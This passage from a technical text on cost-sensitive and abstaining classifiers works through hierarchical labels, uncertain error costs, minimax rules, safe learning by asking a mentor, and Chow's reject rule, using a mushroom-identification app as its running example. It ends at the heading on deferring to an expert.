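To choose between levels, the program needs a cost for vagueness. A simple one is the number of steps along the tree between the answer and the truth. Moving from a group down to one of its subgroups brings the answer one step closer if the truth lies inside the subgroup and takes it one step further away if it doesn't, so the move is worthwhile if the subgroup has a probability above 0.5. The best answer is therefore the deepest node with a probability above 0.5. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) recovers this known result from a more general method. For the photograph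 in the table, that node is Amanita. If each extra level of detail also carries a penalty c, the threshold rises to (1 + c)/2, so with c = 0.5 the app would need 75% and would answer only "mushroom". The choice of rule matters most when the image leaves real doubt, as Plaud and colleagues illustrate with increasingly blurred photographs.

An older approach starts from a required accuracy. Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), counted an answer as correct if it named the true class or any group containing it. A program could then reach 100% accuracy by calling everything an "entity", so they added a reward for information:

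r(v) = log₂(number of classes) − log₂(number of classes under v)

In the mushroom tree, a species is worth 2 bits, a genus 1 and "mushroom" 0. The program picks the node v with the largest (r(v) + λ) × p(v), and a search finds the λ that just meets the required accuracy. For the example photograph, the program answers "field mushroom" when λ is below about 0.4, "Amanita" when it is between 0.4 and 1.6, and "mushroom" above that.

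On 1,000 ImageNet classes, the ordinary classifier of the time was right on 41.5% of images. With a required accuracy of 90%, the new method named a specific class for 28% of images, gave a group for 55% and answered "entity" for the remaining 17%. It could also often place images from classes missing from its training data in the right group, which an ordinary classifier can't do. This would help the mushroom app, since foragers are bound to find species that weren't in its training data.

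Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, treat a coarser answer as partial abstention. They measure how much a program has answered by

coverage(v) = 1 − log(number of classes under v) / log(number of classes)

so a species counts as 1, a genus in the mushroom tree as 0.5, and "mushroom" as 0, the same as no answer. Their preferred rule, Climbing, starts at the most probable class and moves up until it reaches a node whose probability meets a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 it would go from field mushroom (0.36) to Agaricus (0.38) to "mushroom", whereas the deepest node above 0.5 is Amanita. If the photograph really shows a field mushroom, Climbing has made a correct answer vaguer, while the other rule has replaced it with a wrong one. Raising the threshold can never make a correct Climbing answer wrong.

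They tested the rules on 1,115 ImageNet classifiers, using the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage. Climbing lowered it by about 15% compared with abstaining completely on doubtful images, and the rule that picks the most specific node above the threshold lowered it by 7%. One large network had an error rate of 13% when it always named a class. With a threshold of 0.77, its error rate fell to 4% at a coverage of 0.8.

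The program sets the threshold using a held-out set of labelled images. For each image, it finds the lowest threshold that would have made the answer correct, then sorts these values. For 95% accuracy with 5,000 images, it takes the 4,751st. In repeated trials, accuracy differed from the target by an average of 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for the 2012 method. At a target of 99%, coverage was 0.40, compared with 0.22 for the 2012 method.

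Goren and colleagues use an imaginary brain scan as an example. A classifier gives a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumours, so a program that can only name a tumour or abstain would abstain, while theirs could report with 99% confidence that the tumour is malignant. This works well because the tree has a branch called "malignant", which is the distinction that matters for the patient. In contrast, "a mushroom of the genus Amanita" may help a biologist but doesn't tell a forager whether the mushroom is safe to eat, because the genus includes both edible and poisonous species. An accuracy target of 95% also treats all the remaining errors alike.

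### When close relatives are dangerous

A class tree can give a dangerous mistake a low cost, because it treats mistakes between close relatives as minor. Among the four mushrooms, calling a death cap a Caesar's mushroom could kill somebody, but the tree gives that mistake a cost of 1, the lowest for any error. Calling a death cap a yellow stainer has a cost of 2, although the forager would throw the mushroom away under either label. Hierarchical cross-entropy has the same fault, with a loss of 0.44 for the first mistake and 0.73 for the second.

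In the table, using the tree changed the app's answer from one edible species to another, for a photograph with a 32% chance of showing a poisonous species. Under the app's cost matrix, either edible answer has an expected cost of 320, and "poisonous" has an expected cost of 0.68.

Tree distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't make a missed poisoning worse than a false alarm. Karthik's team proved that under these tree costs, the classifier always picks a species whose probability is above 0.5. But the app has to reject mushrooms that are 99% likely to be edible.

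Giving the branches different weights helps only a little. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) describes a score that gives an answer credit for the weights of the branches it shares with the truth. A user could make some divisions in the tree count for more than others, but the score is still symmetric. The paper calls it insufficient, partly because it doesn't distinguish between errors further down the tree.

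Error costs depend heavily on the choice of tree. In biological classification, people and gorillas belong to the same family, two levels above species, so confusing them costs the same as confusing a dog with a fox. The smallest group that includes both dogs and horses is the mammals, four levels above species. Under a biological tree, Google Photos' tagging of dogs as horses would therefore have counted as twice as bad as its labelling of two Black people as gorillas.

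In WordNet, by contrast, "person" is directly under "organism", while "gorilla" is far down the animal branch, so their lowest shared category is "organism". If the height of that category sets the penalty, calling a person a gorilla gets a high penalty, but calling a person a goldfish or a mushroom gets exactly the same one. WordNet also has a separate entry for humans as a biological species, under the primates, and using that entry gives the gorilla error a low penalty again. With either entry, the penalty does not reflect why the label was an insult.

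WordNet misorders even the errors that Bertinetto's team used to motivate their work. They point out that a driverless car that mistakes a person for a tree has made a much worse error than one that mistakes a lamppost for a tree. But in WordNet, people and trees are both organisms, while a lamppost is an artefact and shares only a higher-level category with a tree, so the hierarchy gives the lamppost error the higher cost.

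Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, took costs from WordNet and also from fifty online workers, who rated how reasonable it would be to confuse each pair of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Training with the workers' ratings lowered accuracy only slightly, from 91.9% to 91.2%, while training with WordNet similarities lowered it to 86.0%. Human ratings therefore seem the better source, but the workers were judging how surprising a mistake was, which can differ from how harmful it is. Most people would find it understandable to confuse two similar mushrooms, even if one of them is deadly.

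Class hierarchies are more useful as a guide to which classes look alike than as a stand-in for costs. Brust and Denzler raised a network's plain ImageNet accuracy from 49.1% to 54.2% by training it on the hierarchy, but the same method gave no gain on CIFAR-100. A classifier is likely to confuse classes that look alike, but their similarity is little guide to what the confusion will cost.

### Grouping classes by harm

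A designer can group the classes by the harm that confusing them would do, instead of borrowing a tree from biology or a dictionary. SnakeCLEF did this with its venomous and harmless snakes. With 1,000 classes, setting a separate cost for each way to mistake one class for another would take 999,000 costs. If the designer assigns those classes to 20 groups, at most 400 costs are needed, including one for errors within each group.

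*Some Mistakes are More Mistaken Than Others*, a 2018 conference talk by Cody Wild of the security company Sophos, proposed a training method based on this idea. Sophos sorts websites into categories, and mistaking a news site for a business site matters much less than mistaking a pornographic site for children's entertainment. In Wild's method, a program first clusters the categories so that confusions within a cluster matter little. The network then trains on two or more cross-entropy losses at once, one for the exact category and the others for clusters of different sizes. The abstract explains the reasoning behind the method but reports no results.

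For the mushroom app, the clusters would be "edible" and "poisonous". Suppose the death cap again has a probability of 0.3 and the two losses have equal weight. If the other 0.7 goes to the yellow stainer, all the probability is in the correct cluster and the total loss is 1.2. If it goes to Caesar's mushroom, the cluster loss adds another 1.2, for a total of 2.4. The dangerous mistake now has the higher loss, the reverse of the result with the biological tree.

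Two problems remain. The cluster loss is also symmetric, so mistaking a field mushroom for a yellow stainer still gets a loss of 2.4. Groups based on harm may also be hard to learn. When Bertinetto and colleagues replaced the iNaturalist tree with a random one, their networks became much worse at keeping errors within a branch, and they warn that the same problem could limit trees designed for a particular application. The division between edible and poisonous species isn't random, but it cuts across genera, so general resemblance is a poor guide to which group a species belongs to.

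A designer can avoid both problems by using the groups only when the program makes its decision. At that point, the program adds up the probabilities in each group and applies the costs of mistaking one group for another. A hospital using the same network could then group the death cap with the deadly galerina, a small brown mushroom that belongs to another genus but contains the same kind of toxin.

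The costs of errors between groups are still essential, even with a tree built entirely around harm. For the photograph in the table, "edible" has a probability of 0.68, so a program that gives the most specific answer with a probability above 0.5 would give the forager the answer "edible".

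## Deciding when the costs are uncertain

The mushroom app's makers may be unsure what a missed poisonous mushroom costs because they don't know what people do with the answers. Suppose a poisonous mushroom labelled "edible" costs 10 for the nine users in ten who only want a name for their photo album, and 10,000 for the tenth, who eats it. A false alarm costs 1 for everyone. If the app can't tell these users apart, it can use the average cost of a missed poisonous mushroom for all of them, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,009.

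### Why the average cost is enough

The proof takes two steps. Let the costs C(a,y) be uncertain, and write E for the average over everything that is uncertain. For a photograph x, the expected cost of decision a is

E[C(a,y) | x] = Σ_k p(k|x) E[C(a,k) | x, y = k]

where the last term is the average cost of a in the cases where the true class is k. Now assume that the costs are independent of the true class given the input. For the app, this means that among people who send the same photograph, those who plan to eat the mushroom are no more likely than the others to have found a poisonous one. Knowing the class then doesn't change the average cost, and the formula becomes

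Σ_k p(k|x) C̄(a,k)

where C̄(a,k) is the average of C(a,k) for that input. This is the rule that Elkan starts from, with the average cost matrix in place of a known one. The spread of the costs has dropped out, so the app should make the same decisions as if every missed poisonous mushroom cost exactly 1,009.

The threshold for answering "edible" is therefore a 1/1,010 chance of poison. Using the most likely cost, 10, instead of the average would raise the threshold to 1/11, or about 9%, so the app would answer "edible" for a mushroom with a 1% chance of being poisonous. That answer has an expected cost of 0.01 × 1,009 = 10.09, compared with 0.99 for "poisonous".

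Averaging also requires a common unit. With a single cost matrix, only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision, but when several matrices are averaged, their scales matter too. Suppose one expert puts a lost meal at 1 and a poisoning at 1,000, and another puts them at 10 and 1,000. The average matrix has costs of 5.5 and 1,000, a ratio of about 182. Averaging the experts' ratios, 1,000 and 100, gives 550. The ratio of 182 is right if both experts measure harm in the same unit, which is hard to check when they are describing different people's suffering.

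Russell (2022) generalizes this result in *If We Succeed*. He writes that uncertainty about an objective that nobody can resolve "can be integrated out of any decision problem", which leaves an equivalent problem with a definite, average objective. He adds that this no longer works when a machine can get more evidence about the true objective.

### What a question is worth

The app could get such evidence by asking, "Do you plan to eat this?" The table shows the expected costs for a mushroom with a 1% chance of being poisonous.

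| | Missed poisoning costs 10 | Missed poisoning costs 10,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| "Edible" | 0.10 | 100 | 10.09 |
| "Poisonous" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Better answer in each case | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.189 |

Without the question, the app does best by always answering "poisonous", at a cost of 0.99. With it, the app can answer "edible" to users who are labelling photos and "poisonous" to those who plan to eat the mushroom, at an average cost of 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.189. Asking is therefore worth up to 0.80 of a lost meal. If answering the question bothers users more than that, the app should not ask and should decide using the average costs.

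The value of asking whether the user will eat the mushroom depends on q, the chance that it is poisonous. Between 1/1,010 and 1/11, the value is 0.9 − 9.9q, because the app can answer "edible" for the nine users in ten who say they won't eat it. Below 1/1,010, the app would call the mushroom edible without asking, so asking instead protects the one user in ten who will eat it. The value peaks at 0.89 when q is 1/1,010, where the two answers are equally good on average. Above 1/11 or below about 1/10,000, asking has no value because both kinds of user should get the same answer.

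For one mushroom, an expert's identification is worth slightly more than the user's answer about eating. It is worth 0.99 lost meals because it removes all the expected cost. But the expert has to look at every mushroom, while the app can store the user's answer. For a basket of 20 mushrooms that each have a 1% chance of being poisonous, the user's single answer is worth about 16 lost meals.

Russell builds a wider proposal for AI on this exception. In what he calls an assistance game, a robot's job is to pursue an objective that the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible objectives and updates it from what the person says and does. One result is that if the robot is uncertain about the person's preferences, letting the person switch it off never has a negative expected value.

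People's behaviour is imperfect evidence, though. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. A mushroom app could make the same error about a user who often eats doubtful mushrooms. The user may not know the risk, and an app that inferred a low cost of poisoning would be most lenient with the people in most danger.

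### When costs and classes are linked

The proof fails if the costs depend on the true class in a way that the input doesn't reveal. A well-known example is a charity choosing who to send letters to. *Towards Cost-Sensitive Learning for Real-World Applications* (Liu and Zhou, 2012) describes the data, from a 1998 data-mining contest. A letter costs $0.68. Some people give more than $100, others give about $5, and many give nothing. If somebody has a 5% chance of giving, a letter is worthwhile only if the likely gift is above $13.60.

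Suppose each person in half of a mailing list has a 1% chance of giving $100, and each person in the other half has a 9% chance of giving $5. The average probability is 5% and the average size of a possible gift is $52.50, and their product is $2.63 per letter. The true expected gift is 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0.45 = $0.73 per letter, because the people who would give more seldom reply. A charity that used the first figure would expect almost four times as much money as it got.

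In *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan describe a program that learns from past records to estimate the probability of each class and the cost of an error separately for each new case. The charity knows the size of a gift only for people who gave, and they aren't typical of everyone on the list. Zadrozny and Elkan corrected for this with a method based on the work of the economist James Heckman, which models how cases get into the records as well as what the records contain. On the charity data, their approach did better than MetaCost, the relabelling method that uses a fixed cost matrix.

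The app's makers could perhaps use hospital bills in the same way to learn how the cost of a poisoning varies between regions. They would also need the correction, since the bills cover only people who reached a hospital.

### Averages that hide the worst case

Under the average-cost rule, a 10% chance of losing 10,000 is as bad as a certain loss of 1,000. Many people would disagree. They can put some of their aversion to risk into the cost matrix, for example by squaring the costs. The certain loss then becomes 1 million, while the uncertain one averages 10 million. The proof still applies to the squared costs, but it doesn't help somebody who wants to limit the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, because no average represents that goal.

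The average cost may also be impossible to estimate. Suppose the chance that a missed poisonous mushroom costs more than m is m^(−1.1), for every m above 1. The average cost is 11, but 40% of it comes from cases that cost more than 10,000, and only about 1 case in 25,000 costs that much. Records of 1,000 cases have a 4% chance of including even one, so the average in the records will usually be much too low. If the exponent were −1, the average would be infinite, and the expected-cost rule would classify every mushroom as poisonous.

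This kind of tail risk matters less for a single mushroom, which can kill at most everyone at the table, than for an error that can spread, such as a wrong database entry that misleads thousands of foragers. For errors that can spread, a limit on how often the app may make its most dangerous mistake would be easier to defend than an estimate of average harm, although the makers would need a great many test cases to show that the app stays within the limit.

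### Using a range of costs

Experts disagree about costs and circumstances change, as Liu and Zhou point out, and an expert can give a range much more easily than a precise figure. Their method, CISVM, fixes the cost of a false alarm at 1 and needs only the lowest and highest plausible cost of a miss. It is a version of the support vector machine, a classifier that gives each input a score and is trained to keep the scores of the two classes well apart on either side of zero.

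For the app's range of 100 to 10,000, CISVM would first train for the worst case. A poisonous mushroom would add to the loss unless its score reached 10,000, while an edible one would need a score of only −1 or below. Because the worst case may be far from the truth, the method would then choose among several trained versions by their cost at the midpoint of the range, 5,050. Both steps give more weight to the higher costs in the range.

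*Learning with Cost Intervals* (Liu, 2010) reports that CISVM did significantly better than ordinary support vector machines trained with the minimum, middle or maximum cost. A second method, CODIS, needs a probability distribution over the costs. It draws a random cost for each training example, trains a classifier, repeats this several times and combines the results. It reduced the expected loss by 60% more than a support vector machine trained with the average cost.

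This result is surprising, given the proof above. Liu and Zhou write that minimising the loss at the average cost generally differs from minimising the average loss over all the costs. But the two goals are identical here, because the loss they define is linear in the cost and they assume that costs are independent of the examples. The gain more likely comes from combining several classifiers, which often helps on its own, or from the support vector machine's training loss, which only approximates the real cost. A comparison with a similar group of classifiers, all trained at the average cost, would show whether the cost distribution contributes anything.

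### The minimax classifier and its overcaution

A minimax classifier has the lowest possible cost in the worst case. Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, assume that the user can supply a finite list of possible cost matrices, perhaps one from each expert. The goal is to find the classifier h that achieves

min over h of (max over C of the total cost of h under C)

They first delete every matrix whose two costs are both no higher than those of another matrix. For the rest, they consider the curve of best available trade-offs between false alarms and misses. As false alarms increase along this curve, the total cost under any one matrix falls to a minimum and then rises. The highest of these total costs is therefore lowest either at the minimum for one matrix or at a point where the costs under two matrices are equal. So a program never has to balance more than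 two matrices at once. A list of 20 becomes 20 problems with one matrix and 190 with two.

Wang and Tang tested this on ten datasets with randomly generated costs. One of them described 8,124 mushrooms by 22 features. With 20 matrices, the average worst-case cost on test data was 2,040, compared with 4,269 for a program that considered only one matrix at a time. A program that considered all 20 at once did worse, at 6,114. In theory it should have done at least as well, and Wang and Tang attribute the result to their simple training procedure. They consider only two classes and leave larger numbers of classes for later work.

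They also criticise cost intervals for rescaling every matrix so that a false alarm costs 1. In the earlier example, the two experts agree that a poisoning costs 1,000, but the first puts a lost meal at 1 and the second at 10. On the original scale, the second expert's costs are never lower than the first's, so the second matrix is the worst case for every classifier. After rescaling, a poisoning still costs 1,000 in the first matrix but only 100 in the second, so the first becomes the worst case.

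Minimax is overcautious because it ignores how likely each cost matrix is. In the photo album example, both matrices have a false-alarm cost of 1, so the one with a poisoning cost of 10,000 dominates, and the minimax classifier trains on it alone. It would do the same if only one user in a million ate the mushrooms. The average cost of a missed poisonous mushroom would then be about 10.01. For a mushroom with a 0.1% chance of being poisonous, "edible" would have an expected cost of 0.01 and "poisonous" one of 0.999. The minimax classifier would still answer "poisonous", at about a hundred times the expected cost.

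The method is also very sensitive to who writes the list, because one expert can override everyone else by adding a matrix with a poisoning cost of a million. Minimax makes most sense when every matrix on the list is a serious possibility and nobody can say which is more likely, or when the matrices belong to different groups of users and the makers don't want any group to do very badly.

### Finding costs by comparison

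People may find it easier to choose between two classifiers than to state a cost. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Gaurush Hiranandani and colleagues, 2018) uses such choices in a method called metric elicitation. A person sees pairs of classifiers, or just their error rates, and picks the better one in each pair. A program infers from these choices how that person weighs the errors. The method covers weighted sums of error rates, such as expected cost, and ratios of such sums, such as F1.

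The search is quick because a person's cost falls to one minimum along the curve of best trade-offs and then rises, a property that Wang and Tang use. Each comparison can therefore rule out the part of the curve on one side. For the mushroom app, the first question might be whether 1,000 extra lost meals are worse than one extra poisoning. If the person thinks the poisoning is worse, the ratio is above 1,000, which halves the range of 100 to 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. After four such answers, the highest remaining ratio is about 1.33 times the lowest.

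Answers become less reliable as the search narrows. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) assumes that people may choose wrongly between two classifiers that are nearly equal by their own standard. These errors limit the precision of the result but do little harm, because either classifier would suit the person about equally well. A more serious problem is that the method requires the person to have a stable preference. Someone asked to weigh 1,000 meals against a poisoning may give a different answer the next day, or when the question mentions a child.

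The same work suggests that developers could also make the comparison by A/B testing, in which different users get different versions of a product. This suits a spam filter, but with the mushroom app, users of one version would suffer extra poisonings before anyone knew which version users preferred.

### Learning without making a mistake

If a single error could be fatal, a program may do better to ask about inputs it can't judge than about costs. In 2008 Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed a strict form of this called "knows what it knows" learning. For each input, the program must either give an answer accurate within a set tolerance or say "I don't know", after which it learns the right answer. With high probability, all the answers it gives must be accurate. The theory limits only how often it may say "I don't know".

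Suppose the program has a list of candidate rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms, and one of them is correct. It answers when all the remaining rules agree and otherwise asks for the correct answer. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so with eight rules it asks at most seven questions and never makes a mistake. A program that instead follows the majority of the remaining rules, and is given the correct answer afterwards, makes at most three mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the rules. With a million rules, the first program may need 999,999 questions, while the second makes at most 19 mistakes. Avoiding every mistake can therefore require a great many questions, and the method gives no guarantee if the correct rule isn't on the list.

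Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow some mistakes but require the total risk of catastrophe to stay close to that of a mentor. By catastrophe they mean any harm that nobody can repair. A program receives T inputs one after another and for each one either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action. Let μ_t be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t if none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these numbers, and the program's regret is

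(product of μ_t for the mentor) − (product of μ_t for the program)

The aim is for both the total regret and the share of inputs that need a question to approach zero as T grows. Most learning theory only requires the average regret per step to approach zero, which would allow any number of disasters if they were rare enough.

The program never observes μ_t, because people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It relies instead on local generalization, the assumption that if the program faces input x and takes the mentor's action for another input x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L × (distance between x and x′), for some constant L.

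Even with this assumption, a program that asks too rarely can be almost certain to fail. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections on a line from 0 to 1, L is 1, and the program asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The program never asks about at least nine-tenths of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess adds 1/40,000 to the risk on average, but together they leave the program about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

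The problem becomes solvable if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. The program keeps a weight for each rule and lowers it when the rule disagrees with the mentor. It asks the mentor at random times, and also whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen for a similar enough input in an earlier question. The weights make mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits how bad each one can be.

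Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a cleaner version of the argument. If ε is the largest distance at which the program acts alone, a mistake adds at most Lε to the risk, so the total added risk is at most

L × ε × (expected number of mistakes)

For inputs described by n numbers, setting ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) makes the number of mistakes grow roughly as T^(1/(2n+2)). The added risk and the share of inputs that need a question then both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The guarantee extends to programs whose actions change what happens next, such as one that controls a robotic vehicle, where driving well afterwards can't make up for a crash.

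With a million inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)) is about 3% when n is 1, 10% when n is 2, 53% when n is 10 and 93% when n is 100. A photograph contains thousands of numbers, so the guarantee would allow the mushroom app to ask about nearly every picture. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

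Local generalization is also doubtful for mushrooms. A death cap and an edible lookalike can produce nearly identical photographs that require opposite answers. If two such pictures are 0.01 apart and the wrong answer carries a 50% risk of death, L must be at least 50, which makes the guarantee very weak. According to the 2025 paper, a good description of the inputs would place such cases far apart. The program doesn't need that description itself, but it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is, which nobody has.

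This theory is attractive when costs are unknown because the program never uses a cost matrix. The guarantee holds at once for every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalization, much as one omnipredictor works for many losses. But the program only learns to be about as safe as its mentor, so it needs a mentor who is almost always right. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.

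The theory also counts questions separately from harm. The 2025 paper notes that one could combine them into a single objective, but that how to weigh one against the other is unclear. The makers of a mushroom app would have to choose a weighting anyway, because experts charge for their time. Chow's rule, the standard rule for abstention, takes that price as an input.

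## The rule for abstaining

The standard rule for abstaining comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Worn print makes some characters hard to recognise, and a machine can either guess what they are or reject them. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) assigned a weight to the consequences of each decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost.

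Under uniform costs, the best label is the most probable class, and its expected cost is 1 minus its probability. If abstaining costs c, it is cheaper than answering when

max_y p(y|x) < 1 − c

The highest class probability is often called the classifier's confidence. If abstaining costs 0.1, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least 90%.

With two classes, a classifier's confidence in its best guess is never below 1/2, so abstaining is pointless at a cost of 1/2 or more. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) keeps the cost below 1/2 for any number of classes, so a classifier always abstains when its best guess is more likely to be wrong than right. With 1,000 classes, however, confidence can fall to 0.001, so abstaining can be worthwhile at any cost below 0.999.

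If the errors have unequal costs, the classifier should abstain when even its cheapest label has an expected cost above c:

min_a Σ_y p(y|x) C(a,y) > c

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) uses this general form and notes that Chow's 1970 analysis considered only uniform costs. The cost of abstaining can also vary from input to input, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, an expert may charge more for difficult species.

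The rule is useful only if the cost of abstaining is above zero. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, study language models that check scientific claims. They assume that wrongly supporting a claim costs more than wrongly refuting one, and that abstaining costs nothing. Under those costs alone, a model should abstain whenever its answer has any chance of being wrong, so they use a separate confidence threshold to control how often their system answers.

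### Three decisions about a mushroom

Suppose that abstaining costs a user of the mushroom app 0.5, half as much as a lost meal, because an expert has to look at the mushroom before dinner. Assume for now that the expert is always right. If q is the chance that the mushroom is poisonous, answering "edible" has an expected cost of 1,000q, which is below 0.5 when q is less than 0.0005. Answering "poisonous" has an expected cost of 1 − q, which is below 0.5 when q is more than 0.5. The app should abstain when q is between those two values.

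| Chance of poison | "Edible" | "Poisonous" | Abstain | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | "Edible" |
| 0.2% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Abstain |
| 3% | 30.00 | 0.97 | 0.50 | Abstain |
| 92% | 920.00 | 0.08 | 0.50 | "Poisonous" |

The app should abstain at a 3% chance of poison, even though it is 97% confident that the mushroom is edible. An app that answers whenever its confidence is above 90% would answer "edible", at sixty times the cost of abstaining.

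The app needs a different confidence threshold for each answer, 99.95% for "edible" and 50% for "poisonous". *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also proposed a separate threshold for each class, but because Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the class probabilities contain errors.

At a price of c, the app should abstain when q is between c/1,000 and 1 − c. This range shrinks as the price rises, and it disappears at about 0.999. If a missed poisonous mushroom costs M and a false alarm costs F, the range disappears at a price of

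FM / (F + M)

When one error is far worse than the other, abstaining is worthwhile only if it costs less than a limit just below the cost of the milder error. The app can always answer "poisonous", which costs at most one lost meal, so abstaining can never save more than that. If abstaining costs 0.5 meals, it saves at most about half a meal per mushroom after that cost, and if it costs 0.9, at most a tenth. If the expert replies so late that the user misses dinner anyway, the app might as well answer "poisonous".

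A hospital may have no safe label for a patient who has eaten one of two poisonous mushroom species that need different treatments. Suppose the wrong treatment costs 500 in either case. If the two species are equally likely, both labels have an expected cost of 250. Calling a mushroom expert costs 5, so it would save 245. The hospital should call whenever the less likely species has a probability above 1%.

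### Coverage and selective risk

The price of abstaining can be hard to set, especially, as Franc and colleagues point out, when errors and abstentions come in different units, such as injuries and hours of work. Engineers can instead describe a classifier by two figures. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those inputs:

selective risk = (total loss on answered inputs) / (number of answered inputs)

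A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. To get the lowest possible curve, the program answers the inputs in order of the expected cost of their best label, starting with the lowest. Suppose the app is given 10,000 mushrooms: 6,000 with a 0.01% chance of being poisonous, 2,000 with a 0.2% chance, 1,000 with a 3% chance and 1,000 with a 92% chance. For simplicity, the table adds one whole group at a time.

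| Group added | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 92% chance | 10% | 0.08 |
| 0.01% chance | 70% | 0.10 |
| 3% chance | 80% | 0.21 |
| 0.2% chance | 100% | 0.36 |

An engineer can set a cost for abstaining, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which is to answer when the expected cost is below some threshold. A coverage target therefore implies a cost for abstaining, and if the app's makers insist on 70% coverage, the app behaves as if that cost were between 0.10 and 0.97. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes limiting how often a classifier may abstain, to avoid relying on costs and exact probabilities. Such limits make the method easier to use, but they still involve a trade-off between errors and abstentions.

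Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that describe images. The area gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels that no user would choose.

Many risk-coverage curves also use the error rate as the loss and rank inputs by confidence. This would be a mistake for the 10,000 mushrooms. Suppose the app shows the most probable label and abstains when its confidence is below 90%. It then labels all the mushrooms, with an expected error rate of 1.1% and an average cost of 3.47. At a threshold of 95%, it abstains on the group with a 92% chance of poison, which it could safely have called poisonous. The error rate among its answers falls to 0.4%, but their average cost rises to 3.84.

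### Thresholds and trained selectors

The simplest abstaining classifier is an ordinary network that abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. Sarkar and colleagues point out that no other score works better if the probabilities are calibrated and all errors cost the same. If the costs are unequal, the network can instead abstain when even the label with the lowest expected cost exceeds a cost threshold.

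*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared plain confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much its output varies. The two methods did about equally well on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, plain confidence had a top-1 error of 10%, while Monte Carlo dropout had more than 20%. Training several networks and combining their outputs can give better estimates of uncertainty, according to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), but it takes more computation.

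A threshold leaves the network trained on every kind of input, including those it will later decline to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, compare this to an exam with ten questions, one per topic, of which students have to answer five. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten. Their network, SelectiveNet, therefore learns to classify and to abstain at the same time. It has one output for the label, one for whether to answer, and a second label output that it uses only in training. For a target coverage of t, the loss is

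½ (selective risk + 32 × max(0, t − coverage)²) + ½ (ordinary loss of the second label output)

The squared term penalises the network for answering too few inputs. The second label output makes the network learn from all the training images. Without that output, the network would concentrate on a subset of images before it had learned useful features.

On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.32% at 70% coverage, compared with 0.42% for a confidence threshold. In a later comparison from *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), SelectiveNet had the higher error rate at 90% coverage, 11.4% against 10.3%, and the lower one at 85% coverage, 8.1% against 9.2%. Each figure had a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so neither method was clearly better. SelectiveNet also needs separate training for each coverage target, whereas an engineer can change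 a confidence threshold at any time.

Learning with rejection assigns a loss to abstaining instead of setting a coverage target. The loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for an abstention. Because this loss jumps between values, a program can't minimise it directly, so researchers replace it with a smoother surrogate loss. They try to prove that the surrogate is consistent, meaning that with enough data, minimising it leads to the same decisions as Chow's rule.

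Some of these methods train a classifier together with a second function that decides when to abstain. Charoenphakdee and colleagues report that an early method of this kind wasn't consistent when there were more than two classes, and that ordinary cross-entropy with a confidence threshold could beat it in practice. Their own method uses the fact that Chow's rule depends only on whether a probability is above a threshold. With two classes, the method trains two cost-sensitive classifiers with different thresholds and abstains when they disagree. For the mushroom app, one classifier would answer "poisonous" when the chance of poison is above 0.05%, and the other when it is above 50%.

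### Learning to defer to an expert

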